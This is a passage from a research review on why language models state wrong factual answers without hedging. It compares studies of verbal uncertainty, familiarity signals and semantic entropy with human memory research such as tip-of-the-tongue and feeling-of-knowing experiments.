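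In Llama-3-8B, 1,406 errors were association-driven and 7,381 were not. The association-driven errors were concentrated among popular names, where they made up 14% of all answers and nearly a third of the errors. The model produced them through much the same internal steps as correct recall. Detectors reached an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 on the other errors but only 0.48 to 0.69 on these. When the model was trained to decline while keeping its correct answers, it learned to decline on 82% of the other errors but only 33% of the association-driven ones.

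Near misses such as Chicago are therefore the errors that a familiarity signal is least likely to catch. But Cheang and colleagues sorted errors by how much they depended on the name, not by how close the right answer came, so Honolulu may have been a close second to Chicago or far behind. None of these studies tested the gate on questions with two nearly tied answers, so the claim that it fails to detect near ties is still an inference.

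Some evidence also suggests that the gate responds to more than names. Lu and colleagues' results show that the relation affects whether a model answers. Ferrando and colleagues also found a direction in a small Gemma chat model whose activity just before the answer separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. This direction responds to text about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. The model had not declined any of the questions in this test, so it evidently carried some information about likely errors that did not lead it to decline. Familiarity may account for part of the 0.73, since models make more errors about obscure names.

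Even a perfect gate would only determine whether the model answers or declines. In the experiments on Claude, turning down the "known answer" features for Michael Jordan produced words like "Underspecified" rather than a hedged answer such as "probably basketball". A direct test would compare two questions about the same well-known person, one where a single answer is clearly the most likely and one where two answers are almost equally likely. If the "can't answer" features were equally inactive for both, that would confirm that the gate does not detect near ties between answers.

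## The view that hedging words are not connected to the model's doubt

A model that answers a question can still write "probably Lyon" instead of "Lyon". A fourth explanation for why models seldom do this is that they learn when to hedge from the style of their training text and from post-training. On this view, hedges depend more on genre, topic and instructions than on how close the candidate answers are in probability.

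Pretraining gives some reason to expect that hedging words are not connected to the model's doubt. The training loss rewards a model for predicting "possibly" wherever a writer used it, and the writer's doubt differs from the model's. An art historian with two conflicting parish records may write that a painter "possibly came from Lyon". If many texts repeat that sentence, the model can be nearly certain of how it continues. Another painter's birthplace may appear only once, in a catalogue that gives it without a hedge. The model is likely to be unsure of that birthplace, but nothing in the text links the model's doubt to the word "possibly".

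### How often wrong answers carry a hedge

About three quarters of wrong answers contained no hedge in a pre-registered study by Sadi and colleagues, who fixed their hypotheses before scoring any answers. They put 142 factual questions to five open models: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super. Each question had a complete version and one that left out the person or thing it was about. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The researchers instructed the models to give accurate, concise answers and did not mention uncertainty.

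The errors were unhedged in 75.3% of cases, ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Only 2.1% of all errors used emphatic words like "definitely". The raters did not count "likely" or "generally" as hedges, so somewhat fewer than 75.3% of the errors had no sign of doubt at all. The raters agreed only moderately on the wording at first, and had to reread their definitions and score it again.

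The models did hedge more when they were wrong, in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. These are the approximate counts, worked out from the study's percentages:

| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a hedge | 72 | 128 | 64% |
| Without a hedge | 579 | 390 | 40% |

Overall, 44% of the answers were wrong. Hedges were informative, since 64% of hedged answers were wrong. But five answers in six had no hedge, and 40% of those were still wrong. A reader who trusted every unhedged answer would accept 390 of the 518 errors.

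The AUROC of 0.56 reflects the same problem. If we draw one right and one wrong answer at random, only the wrong one has a hedge in about 22% of draws, and only the right one does in about 8%. In the other 70%, both have a hedge or neither does, so hedging doesn't help identify the right answer.

The incomplete questions should have made doubt more visible, because a model that isn't told which chief the user means has more possible answers to choose from. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of these questions. Of the answers they gave, 52.0% were wrong, compared with 39.1% for complete questions. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers, compared with 22.3% for complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers mentioned the missing information or stated which person or thing the model had assumed. Hedges on right answers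 doubled from 8.2% to 16.4%, so the missing information did affect the models' wording, but not in a way that separated right answers from wrong ones.

### Whether hedges match a model's own consistency

Sadi and colleagues compared hedges with correctness, which leaves open whether the models were in doubt when they failed to hedge. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, compared hedges with the model's own consistency instead. For an answer that makes a single claim, their measure is

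faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

Decisiveness is how probable a reader would judge the claim to be from its wording alone, which another language model estimates. Confidence is the share of 20 further answers to the same question that don't contradict the claim. In the painter example, "She came from Lyon" has a decisiveness of about 1 and a confidence of about 0.45, so it scores 0.45. If readers take "I think she came from Lyon" to mean 60%, that version scores 0.85. The score doesn't depend on whether she came from Lyon.

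The researchers averaged the scores so that every level of confidence counted equally. A model that never hedges then scores 0.5, because its score on each answer equals its confidence. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three Gemini models on two sets of factual questions. When asked for a one-sentence answer, the models never hedged and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When told to hedge if uncertain, Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on one set, but every other result was below 0.60. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently and stated some inconsistent ones without hedging.

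This comparison assumes that "perhaps" signals the same level of confidence from a model as it does from a person. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) drops that assumption. If a model wrote "perhaps" whenever its answers were highly consistent, the word would still be informative to readers who knew how the model used it. Liu and Cohan told 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain, and tested them on 11 datasets. For each phrase, they averaged the model's confidence, again measured by repeated answers, across the sentences that contained it.

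The model's average confidence was similar for different phrases. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of these averages was typically 8% to 29% of their mean, depending on the model. If the mean were 0.80 and the standard deviation were 20% of it, a typical phrase would be about 0.16 from the mean. The phrases also changed meaning between tasks. Using a phrase's average to predict the model's confidence gave an average error of 0.08 to 0.16 on the same dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 on a different one.

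The models ranked the phrases fairly consistently across datasets, but largely because the researchers included "no hedge" as one of the phrases. Without it, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whether these models hedge gives some information about their confidence, but whether they choose "possibly" or "probably" gives much less.

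In seven of the 13 models, the average confidence behind a phrase also had a correlation above 0.6 with the model's accuracy on the dataset. We would expect this if a model wrote "I think" at a fairly steady rate regardless of its confidence in the particular answer, because answers to easy questions are more consistent anyway.

*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) treats the uncertainty of a model's wording as a single direction in its internal representation. It compares this with semantic entropy, which measures how much the model's possible answers differ in meaning. The two did not always match in Llama 3.1, and the paper attributes confident errors to cases where semantic entropy was high but the wording was certain. Some mismatches are harmless. For example, a model that declines a question every time expresses uncertainty but has low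 semantic entropy, because all its replies mean the same thing.

### What "very likely" means from a model

Even a model that chose its phrases carefully could mislead readers if the answers it called "very likely" were right less often than those a person called "very likely". Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, took the probabilities that people attach to 115 phrases from earlier psychology studies. They then had GPT-4o answer science questions with such phrases and calculated, for each phrase, the value that best predicted whether its answers were right.

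| Phrase | What people take it to mean | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 0.92 | 0.677 |
| very likely | 0.853 | 0.355 |
| sure | 0.83 | 0.839 |
| likely | 0.655 | 0.000 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.710 |

By these figures, GPT-4o was more reliable when it wrote "I think" than when it wrote "almost certain". The last column describes how the phrases related to correct answers on one set of questions, not how GPT-4o would define them. Some of the values look unstable. The value of exactly zero for "likely" probably rests on very few answers, and "very likely" has the same fitted value as "can" and "reasonable to assume".

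When Duan and colleagues used the human meanings to predict which answers were right, they did better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, where the AUROC was 0.41, meaning that more confidently worded answers tended to be wrong more often. Values fitted to one model's answers also predicted which of another model's answers were right, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.72. Models therefore seem to hedge in some of the same ways, perhaps because they learned from similar text.

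### Hedging by the conventions of the training text

*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest example of hedging as a learned convention, a small model trained only on Classical Chinese, the literary language of imperial China. The model had no post-training, so its hedges could only have come from its training text. The researchers first checked that it could distinguish real from invented history, using perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model. Invented events had 2.39 times the perplexity of real ones.

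The model nevertheless hedged more on familiar topics (8.3% of responses) than on unfamiliar ones (3.5%). The researchers trace this to a polite formula in the classics, where an official says "This foolish minister does not know" and then gives a detailed, confident answer. The model produces the formula in response to questions in a familiar style, but not to questions about unfamiliar things.

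Other base models also followed the style of their training text. Four GPT-2 models, trained on English web pages, hedged in about 3% to 6% of responses, with no significant difference between known and unknown topics. Three Japanese models trained on Wikipedia and other web text hedged in at most 0.7%. This fits the earlier suggestion that unhedged wording comes partly from encyclopaedic writing.

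The evidence is weak in places. The Classical Chinese figures come from seven snapshots of a single training run, the researchers counted hedges by keyword, and the Japanese models answered only five questions of each kind. The largest model had about 1.6 billion parameters. The training texts also differed in more than style, so Chen and colleagues go too far when they conclude that convention entirely determines how often a model hedges. Still, if a model's hedges expressed doubt, it would be hard to explain why it hedges more on familiar topics.

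Post-training can partly connect hedging words to the model's doubt. Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning consistently improved the calibration of hedges and stated percentages, even though it worsened the calibration of token probabilities. Reward models that give higher scores to confident wording may counteract this improvement.

### "I think" usually comes before the name

A model that begins with "I think" also has to detect the near tie before it has written either city, as it does with "probably Lyon". *CALIBER* makes a similar point about stated confidence. An estimate given before the answer can depend only on the question, while one given afterwards can also depend on the answer.

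The nearest evidence comes from *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026), which asked models to estimate their chance of being right before attempting a question and again after answering it. On factual questions, the AUROC of these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.66 to 0.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five open models improved by 0.04 to 0.08. Each gain is about as large as the variation between runs, but all seven models improved, so answering first probably improves the estimates a little.

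Order does not seem to be the main obstacle, though. Kale also trained simple classifiers on the open models' internal states before the answer. On factual questions, these classifiers reached an average AUROC of about 0.70, compared with about 0.66 for the confidence that the same models stated after answering. The internal states therefore contained more usable information about likely errors than the stated confidence did. However, these experiments measured percentages given on request, and a spontaneous "I think" may work differently.

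*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that a representation of confidence forms automatically while the model generates its answer, and that the model retrieves it later if someone asks for a rating. If hedges depend on that same representation, an "I think" at the start of a reply comes too early to use it. None of these studies tested whether hedges depend on it, so the idea that word order prevents accurate hedging remains a hypothesis.

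Researchers could test whether word order matters by comparing "I think she came from Lyon" with "She came from Lyon, I think" on questions where the model's top answers are known to be nearly tied. If order matters, the later hedge should match the model's doubt better. Japanese is a natural comparison because speakers often soften a claim with a particle at the end of the sentence. Terranova and colleagues found better calibration in English than in Japanese or the other languages they tested, but models usually see far more English in training, so this result is weak evidence about word order.

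A hedge after the name has its own weakness, because the model is then judging an answer it has just given. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) placed the same answer in either the assistant's message or the user's, measured the model's confidence in it, and concluded that models are overconfident about answers they gave themselves.

### Models can hedge usefully when asked

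The strongest evidence against this view is that a simple instruction can make hedges much more informative. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) asked models SimpleQA's short factual questions, first with no mention of uncertainty and then with an instruction to hedge when unsure. They converted the hedges into numbers using a small model trained on people's ratings. In a separate test, they asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage. The table shows how well each form of confidence separated right from wrong answers, measured by AUROC.

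| Model | Hedges, no instruction | Hedges, told to hedge when unsure | Stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

The instruction also cut Claude Sonnet 4's calibration error from 0.54 to 0.20. Tao and colleagues conclude that models are aware of their uncertainty but need an explicit prompt to express it. They also found that GPT-5's hedges improved substantially when it wrote about 1,000 tokens of reasoning before answering. The order problem would predict this, since the model can then compare candidate answers before it chooses a hedge, but reasoning also changes the answers themselves.

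These results are more favourable than those of Yona and colleagues, partly because the two studies measured different things. Yona and colleagues left declined questions out, but Tao and colleagues counted them as zero confidence, so a model could score well by declining questions it would have got wrong, without hedging any better. This probably helped GPT-5 mini, which declines many SimpleQA questions. On an easier set of questions, its hedges reached only 0.54 without the instruction and 0.60 with it. Tao and colleagues also compared hedges with correctness, and a model can do well on that test by hedging on every obscure subject, whether or not it gives two answers similar probabilities. It might write "I think" about the painter because she is obscure, even if it gave Lyon 99%.

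The differences between the columns are harder to explain if a model has a single sense of doubt that it only needs permission to express. Claude Sonnet 4 separated right from wrong answers well with hedges and no better than chance with percentages, while GPT-5 did the reverse. If hedges and percentages drew on the same internal signal equally well, a model that was good at one should have been good at the other. It seems more likely that training connects each to the model's doubt separately, and that developers have done this to different degrees.

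## How people signal doubt about a memory, and where models differ

When people say "I think she came from Lyon", the hedge often reflects how the attempt to remember went. Psychologists have studied this sense of doubt since the 1960s, mostly by asking people about answers they couldn't produce. Their results are useful for comparing people with language models, partly because people also misjudge what they know.

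### The tip of the tongue

The best-known example is the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which someone can't recall a word but feels close to it. Cleary and Schwartz (2025), in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, describe it as a feeling that one can or will retrieve something from memory.

Brown and McNeill (1966), in *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon*, found a way to induce the tip-of-the-tongue state. They read 56 students the definitions of 49 uncommon words, such as "nepotism" and "sampan" (a small Asian boat). Students who felt a word was about to come back guessed its first letter and number of syllables, and listed any other words that came to mind. They reported 360 such states, and in 233 the researchers could establish which word the student had been looking for.

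In those 233 cases, the students guessed the first letter correctly 57% of the time. The researchers couldn't calculate an exact chance level, but the words that students listed as similar to the missing one only in meaning give a rough idea of it. Of these, 8% began with the right letter, compared with 49% of the words that students thought sounded like the missing one.

When students were trying to recall "sampan", the words that came to mind included "Saipan", "Siam" and "sarong", as well as "barge" and "houseboat". The students wrote these down knowing that none was the word they wanted, whereas a language model might give any of them as its answer.

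Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone introduced a useful distinction for such cases, also in 1966. A memory is available if the person has stored it, and accessible if the person can retrieve it with the cues at hand. In their experiment, people who had learned lists of words recalled more of them when they were shown the names of the words' categories. Some of the words they would have left out without the category names were therefore available but not accessible. Calderon and colleagues make much the same distinction between the facts a model has encoded and those it can recall.

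### The feeling of knowing

A person can also feel that they know an answer without feeling that they are about to recall it. Psychologists call this the feeling of knowing. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested whether this weaker feeling is accurate. People tried to recall the answers to general questions. For each answer they missed, they judged whether they would recognise it, then tried to pick it out from several options. The judgements were fairly accurate in two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, and many later studies have repeated the result.

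Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens (1990) placed the feeling of knowing in a wider framework with two levels. One level does the remembering, and the other tracks how it is going (monitoring) and can change what happens next (control). For example, people keep searching for a name if they feel they know it, and otherwise give up and say so. The framework suggests that a model may state a doubtful fact as certain either because it has no usable signal of its doubt or because that signal doesn't affect what it writes.

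In earlier experiments, Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) found that people with a stronger feeling of knowing searched longer before they stopped. The link was clear when they gave no answer, but it disappeared or even reversed when they gave a wrong one. A confident near miss is a wrong answer, so the model that answers Moscow is more like a person who gives a wrong answer and believes it than like the student who can't find "sampan".

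### Where the feeling comes from

Hart thought the feeling of knowing came from a monitor that could directly detect whether memory held the answer. Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, compares this to a computer that checks its directory for a file's name before trying to open it. Such a monitor would naturally make people's feelings of knowing accurate. Rival accounts say that people infer what they know from other clues.

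One such clue is how familiar the question seems. Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter (1992) had people practise arithmetic problems and then showed them some of the same numbers with a different operation. People tended to feel that they knew the answer to the new problem, although they had never solved it. Koriat reports from other experiments that showing people words from the question beforehand can strengthen their feeling of knowing, while showing them the answer does not. This effect closely resembles the gate in language models that opens for a familiar name, whether or not the model can recall the fact.

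In Koriat's own account, the feeling of knowing an answer depends instead on how much information comes to mind and how easily it comes. People searching for an answer often recall fragments, such as related facts or similar words. They can't check directly whether these are right, so wrong fragments strengthen the feeling as much as right ones. The feeling is usually accurate only because most of what comes to mind is correct.

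To test this, Koriat gave 36 students 95 questions with one-word answers, deliberately including many that tend to attract wrong answers. The students tried to recall each answer and estimated their chance of picking it out from four options. Koriat then scored each question in two ways:

accessibility = students who gave any answer ÷ all students

accuracy of the answers = right answers ÷ answers given

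Suppose 30 of the 36 students answer each of two questions, but 27 of them are right on the first question and only 6 on the second. By Koriat's account, the students who left the questions blank should have about the same feeling of knowing for both, because about as much comes to mind for each. That feeling would be a good sign that they will recognise the answer to the first question, but not the second.

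The results fitted this prediction. Students had stronger feelings of knowing for questions that most people answered, whether right or wrong, regardless of how well they later recognised the correct answers. When most of the answers given were right, stronger feelings went with better recognition. When most were wrong, stronger feelings either went with worse recognition or had no link to it. Koriat concluded that people have no access to their memory beyond what they can retrieve from it.

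Familiarity and retrieved information could both contribute to the feeling of knowing, but neither is a reliable sign that two answers are closely matched. If both Lyon and Marseille come to mind when someone thinks about the painter, Koriat's account implies that the second city should strengthen the feeling. The person may still notice that the two answers conflict, but only by comparing them, which the feeling alone doesn't involve.

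### When people are confidently wrong

Ease of recall, which psychologists call retrieval fluency, can also make people confident in an answer they have already given. Colleen Kelley and Stephen Lindsay (1993) had people read words that included related but wrong answers to questions they would face later. Seeing those wrong answers made people give them faster and more confidently, apparently because they took an answer coming to mind easily as a sign that it was right.

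This is the closest human parallel to a confident near miss. It also resembles knowledge overshadowing, in which a model gives a wrong answer that appeared more often in its training text than the right one. However, Kelley and Lindsay changed people's confidence with a single recent exposure, while overshadowing builds up over many training examples.

People can also remember things that never happened. In a standard experiment, they study a list of related words, such as "thread", "pin", "eye" and "sewing", and often remember seeing "needle", which was not on the list. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 eight such lists and then asked which words it had seen. The model wrongly accepted 11.4% of the missing key words (the equivalents of "needle"), compared with 5.3% of other new words. This is weak evidence for their conclusion that the model resembles people here, because it still rejected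 almost nine in ten of the key words, and two smaller open models rejected them all.

### Words that models recognise but cannot name

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, adapted the tip-of-the-tongue experiment to language models. They collected 2,406 dictionary definitions, 1,503 in English and 903 in Chinese. They left out proper names and reworded the definitions so that models could not simply match them to a dictionary entry. They then asked six open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, to name the word each definition described.

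A word counted as a failure only if the model missed it in all 21 attempts, one with greedy decoding and 20 sampled at temperature 1. Across models, the failure rate ranged from 15% to 29% for the English words and from 57% to 72% for the Chinese words, which were deliberately harder.

The models then tried to pick each word from four options, with the options in four different orders. A failed word counted as recognised if the model chose it in at least three of the four orders, and as unrecognised if the model chose it in at most one. Recognised words outnumbered unrecognised ones by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese.

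A model can pass this test without having stored the word, by choosing the option that best fits the definition. When the researchers replaced the right word with a plausible wrong one, four of the models consistently chose the substitute in 28% to 41% of cases. With harder wrong options, the ratios fell to 5.7 to 1 in English and 3.2 to 1 in Chinese. When a model also had to define the word correctly, they fell to 3.9 to 1 in English and 1.7 to 1 in Chinese, so the Chinese result is much less secure.

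In the more important test, the researchers told the model the first letter of the English word, or the first character of the Chinese one, instead of giving it options, and asked again. They compared this with asking again without a hint and with giving a wrong letter or character.

| New attempt | English words named | Chinese words named |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Correct first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
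| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

One definition described the belief that countries should manage their international relations without consulting others. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" 21 times. After the researchers told it that the word began with "u", it answered "unilateralism" in all 20 samples.

The comparison matters because, as the first row shows, the model missed some words by chance in the first 21 attempts and would have named them on a retry. Compared with a retry alone, the correct hint raised the share of words named by about 50 percentage points in English and 30 in Chinese.

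The hint might also have helped by ruling out other acceptable words. To check this, three annotators reviewed the English failures and judged by majority vote that 330 of the 640 definitions fitted only one word. The hint still added 50.5 points on those 330.

It is harder to tell whether the models recall the word or search for one that fits both the definition and the letter. A search would also explain why they do worse when given a wrong letter. The best evidence against a pure search is a comparison between right words and wrong words that fitted the definition about equally well. The models produced the right word 62% of the time when given its first letter, and the wrong word 33% of the time when given that word's first letter. But the comparison used only 44 English definitions, and there was no clear difference in Chinese.

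### What the models report about their failures

Xia and colleagues also let the models give one of two replies instead of the word. "TOT" (tip of the tongue) meant that the model felt it knew the word but couldn't retrieve it, and "DK" (don't know) meant that it didn't know the word.

How often a model chose "TOT" depended mostly on the model. In a wider set of 14 models, Gemma-3-27B chose it for 4 of the 1,503 English words and Mistral-7B for 1,468. The number of failed words a model could recognise varied much less, from 132 to 521. Brown and McNeill's students also varied less, having between zero and eight tip-of-the-tongue states in a two-hour session.

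To make sure that the report was about the right word, the researchers told a model that its answer was wrong and then asked about the word they had meant. They compared its reports for recognised and unrecognised words with an odds ratio:

odds ratio = odds of "TOT" for a recognised word ÷ odds of "TOT" for an unrecognised word

A ratio of 1 means that the report gives no information about whether the model would recognise the word. The result was 1.06, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1.50. The models may therefore have a slight ability to tell which words they would recognise, but the experiment did not detect one. In Hart's experiments, people's judgements did predict what they would recognise.

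Other signals better predicted whether a model would fail to name a word. The table gives their AUROC across four models in both languages.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probability the model gives to its own answer being correct | 0.72–0.84 |
| Entropy of the 20 sampled answers | 0.73–0.81 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.58–0.72 |
| Probability of "Yes" when asked if it would recognise the word | 0.52–0.70 |
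| Stated confidence, from 0 to 100, that it would recognise the word | 0.50–0.59 |
| Failure rate of the other five models on the same word | 0.86–0.93 |

The first four signals were all better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.52 to 0.84. Stated confidence was about as good as guessing. Xia and colleagues therefore recommend using measured signals rather than a model's own reports to catch answers that may be wrong.

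The comparison, however, makes stated confidence look a little worse than it is. The models rated whether they could pick the word from four options, and they could do that for most of the words they failed to name, so a high rating for such a word was often correct. But the ratings did poorly at predicting which of the failed words a model would recognise, with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. None of the other signals predicted this reliably either.

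The last row of the table also weakens the case for self-knowledge. If other models' failures predict a model's failures better than its own internal states do, the classifier may mostly detect that a word is hard for any model. Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986) ran a similar test on people, comparing a person's feeling of knowing with predictions based on how many other people knew the answer. The person's feeling should be the better predictor only to the extent that it reflects what is particular to that person's memory.

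### Why a first letter helped with words but not with other facts

The first-letter hint had almost no effect when Xia and colleagues tried it on 300 facts from outside the dictionary: 120 capital cities, 90 products of two-digit numbers and 90 chemical elements. The correct hint recovered 2.0% (6 of 303) of the answers that the models failed to produce but could recognise, and a wrong hint recovered 1.3%. For English words, the correct hint recovered 63% of such failures.

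This seems to contradict First-Token Cueing, which corrected between 21.6% and 48.6% of each model's errors on factual questions. Differences in the types of question may explain much of the gap. The four models failed on almost the same number of the 300 facts, from 96 to 101, even though the largest had about ten times as many parameters as the smallest. Those counts are close to the number of multiplication problems, so most of the failures were probably multiplications. Xia and colleagues note that their recognition test counts arithmetic answers as words the model knows but can't produce. A model works out a product instead of recalling it, and the first digit helps little with that. If this is right, the 2.0% is not evidence that hints fail for recalled facts such as capitals.

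The two methods also differ in ways that make their percentages hard to compare.

| | Xia and colleagues | Sok and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | First letter or character, given as a hint in the prompt | First token, placed at the start of the model's reply |
| Errors tested | Wrong in all 21 attempts | Wrong in one greedy attempt |
| What counts as a success | A right answer in any of about 20 attempts | A right answer in one greedy attempt |

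A first token usually reveals more than a single letter because it often contains several. Sok and colleagues found larger gains with longer first tokens, though even one-character tokens helped. The model also has to continue from a token already in its reply, while it can ignore a hint. The errors Sok and colleagues studied were also easier to correct, since they included some that the model would have got right on another attempt. However, Xia and colleagues gave the model more chances to succeed after the hint.

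Sok and colleagues' results in other languages show how much the size of the cue matters. In Russian, the first token is often a single letter, and the gains were among the smallest of the seven languages tested. A Chinese or Korean character narrows down the answer much more, and the gains in those languages were larger. People also recall more when a cue specifies more of what they are looking for.

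### Interference between old and new information

People find it harder to retrieve a fact about something when they have learned many other facts about it. Cao and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-4.1. They gave it lists that paired invented objects and places, then asked whether various pairs had been on the list. When each object and place appeared in only one pair, the model wrongly accepted 17% of new pairs made from the same words. When each appeared in 20 pairs, it accepted 53%. It still recognised nearly all the real pairs, so it had not lost the facts.

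The order of the information affects models differently from people. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, March 2026), the researchers gave 39 models lists in which the value of each category kept changing. For example, "visual art" might first be "impressionism" and later "baroque". They then asked for either the first value or the latest one, using the same lists for both questions.

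With three values per category, average accuracy was about 94% for both the first value and the latest. With 300 values, it fell to 25% for the first and 3% for the latest. Over the whole range of list lengths, every model did better on the first value. People in comparable experiments usually remember the latest information better, because new information disrupts their memory of old information more than the other way around.

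When asked for the latest value, the models gave another value from the right category in 56% of their errors. More than 97% of incorrect responses contained no sign of uncertainty. So if a document first says that the painter came from Lyon and later corrects this to Marseille, a model could repeat the outdated answer without hedging. A single correction should cause far fewer errors than hundreds of updates, though.

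Chattaraj and Raj suggest that early tokens have an advantage because every later token can attend to them, but they did not test this inside the models. The gap between scores for first and latest values varied greatly across models. OpenAI's o1 tied for the highest score on first values but had one of the lowest on latest values, while Claude 4.5 Opus did almost equally well on both. Something about how developers build or train a model must therefore affect the gap.

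The human pattern in this comparison comes from earlier research and depends on the type of experiment. The lists also remained in the prompt, so the study doesn't show which of two conflicting facts a model is more likely to give when it learned both in training.

### Likenesses in behaviour, differences in process

The clearest likeness between people and models is that they behave similarly under similar conditions. Both can recognise answers they fail to produce, and a small part of the answer often brings back the rest. Both are more willing to answer when the question seems familiar. Both can also confidently give a wrong but related answer.

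These similarities don't show that people and models use the same process. A leading explanation of the tip-of-the-tongue state is that the person has found the word's meaning, but its link to the word's sound is too weak to bring the sound to mind. Xia and colleagues found no evidence of a similar division between meaning and form in language models, which build words from tokens and have no separate step that retrieves a word's sound or spelling as a unit.

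It is also unclear how much better people would do on the same questions, because Xia and colleagues did not test people and the human results they cite come from very different material. In one study, people recognised only 33.7% of the general-knowledge answers they had failed to recall, when guessing would have given 25%. The models recognised 89% of the English words they had failed to name. This difference is probably due more to the questions than to memory.

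The difference in self-reports has the same weakness. People's feelings of knowing usually predict recognition, while the models' reports did not. But the models were reporting on words they had got wrong 21 times in a row. Koriat's students were also poor judges of what they knew when a question brought mostly wrong answers to mind. People might do no better than the models on definitions that mislead them as consistently.

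Whichever questions are chosen, a person can search their memory and find nothing, and the student who can't find "sampan" feels that gap. A language model always has some token to write, even when it has stored nothing about the subject, so it may name a city instead of writing "I can't remember."

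## Whether every confident error hides a doubt that could be measured

Software could flag doubtful answers even if a model never wrote "I think", as long as something measurable set them apart. The four explanations for the missing hedges differ on whether such a signal exists every time a model is wrong, and on what it measures.

If the model chooses the first word of its answer by a narrow margin, a signal of doubt about that particular question exists when it makes the choice. Anyone who asked the model the painter question many times would get Marseille almost as often as Lyon. There should also be a signal if the incentive view is right, because a model can only learn to decline doubtful questions if something in it tracks the doubt. Post-training may weaken that signal, since right-or-wrong rewards favour moving all the probability to Lyon. If hedging words are simply not connected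 to the model's doubt, measuring the doubt should reveal many errors that the model stated without a hedge. The prospects for measurement are worst under the name-recognition view, in which the signal mostly reflects how familiar the subject is, so wrong answers about well-known people should often show no doubt at all.

A signal can also find errors without revealing anything about the model's knowledge. Suppose a classifier has learned that models usually get the birthplaces of minor painters wrong. It would flag the answer "Lyon" whether the model gave Marseille almost as much probability or none. The warning would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the model had a doubt it didn't express.

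### Semantic entropy

A model that is unsure of a fact tends to give different answers when someone repeats the question. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a score. Their method has four steps:

1. Put the question to the model ten times at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if another language model judges that each implies the other, given the question.
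3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1. If token probabilities are unavailable, use each group's share of the ten answers.
4. Calculate the entropy of these figures:

semantic entropy = − sum over meanings of P(meaning) × ln P(meaning)

The result is in nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. The table shows it for three possible outcomes of the painter question, calculated from shares of the ten answers.

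| Ten answers | Where she came from | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Lyon, 4 Marseille, 1 Dijon | Marseille | 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.4 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 2.30 | 0.94 nats |
| 10 Lyon | Lyon | 1 × 0 | 0 |
| 10 Lyon | Marseille | 1 × 0 | 0 |

The score reveals the near tie in the first row. It can't distinguish the other two rows because it depends only on the answers, not on the facts. Farquhar and colleagues designed it for errors that vary arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes the wrong one. They say the method doesn't cover errors that a model consistently repeats because it learned them in training.

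Ten matching answers don't prove that the model had no rival answer. If it gave Lyon a 90% probability and Marseille 10%, all ten answers would be Lyon about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The researchers also used a sampling setting that keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of 90%, so Marseille could never appear if Lyon had more than 90%.

Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that treated every wording as a separate answer. Those models, from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, are now old. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) applied a similar measure of how much repeated answers differ to two later commercial models. On SimpleQA, its AUROC was only 0.59 for GPT-4o and 0.53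 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, barely better than guessing.

### Asking the model whether its answer is true

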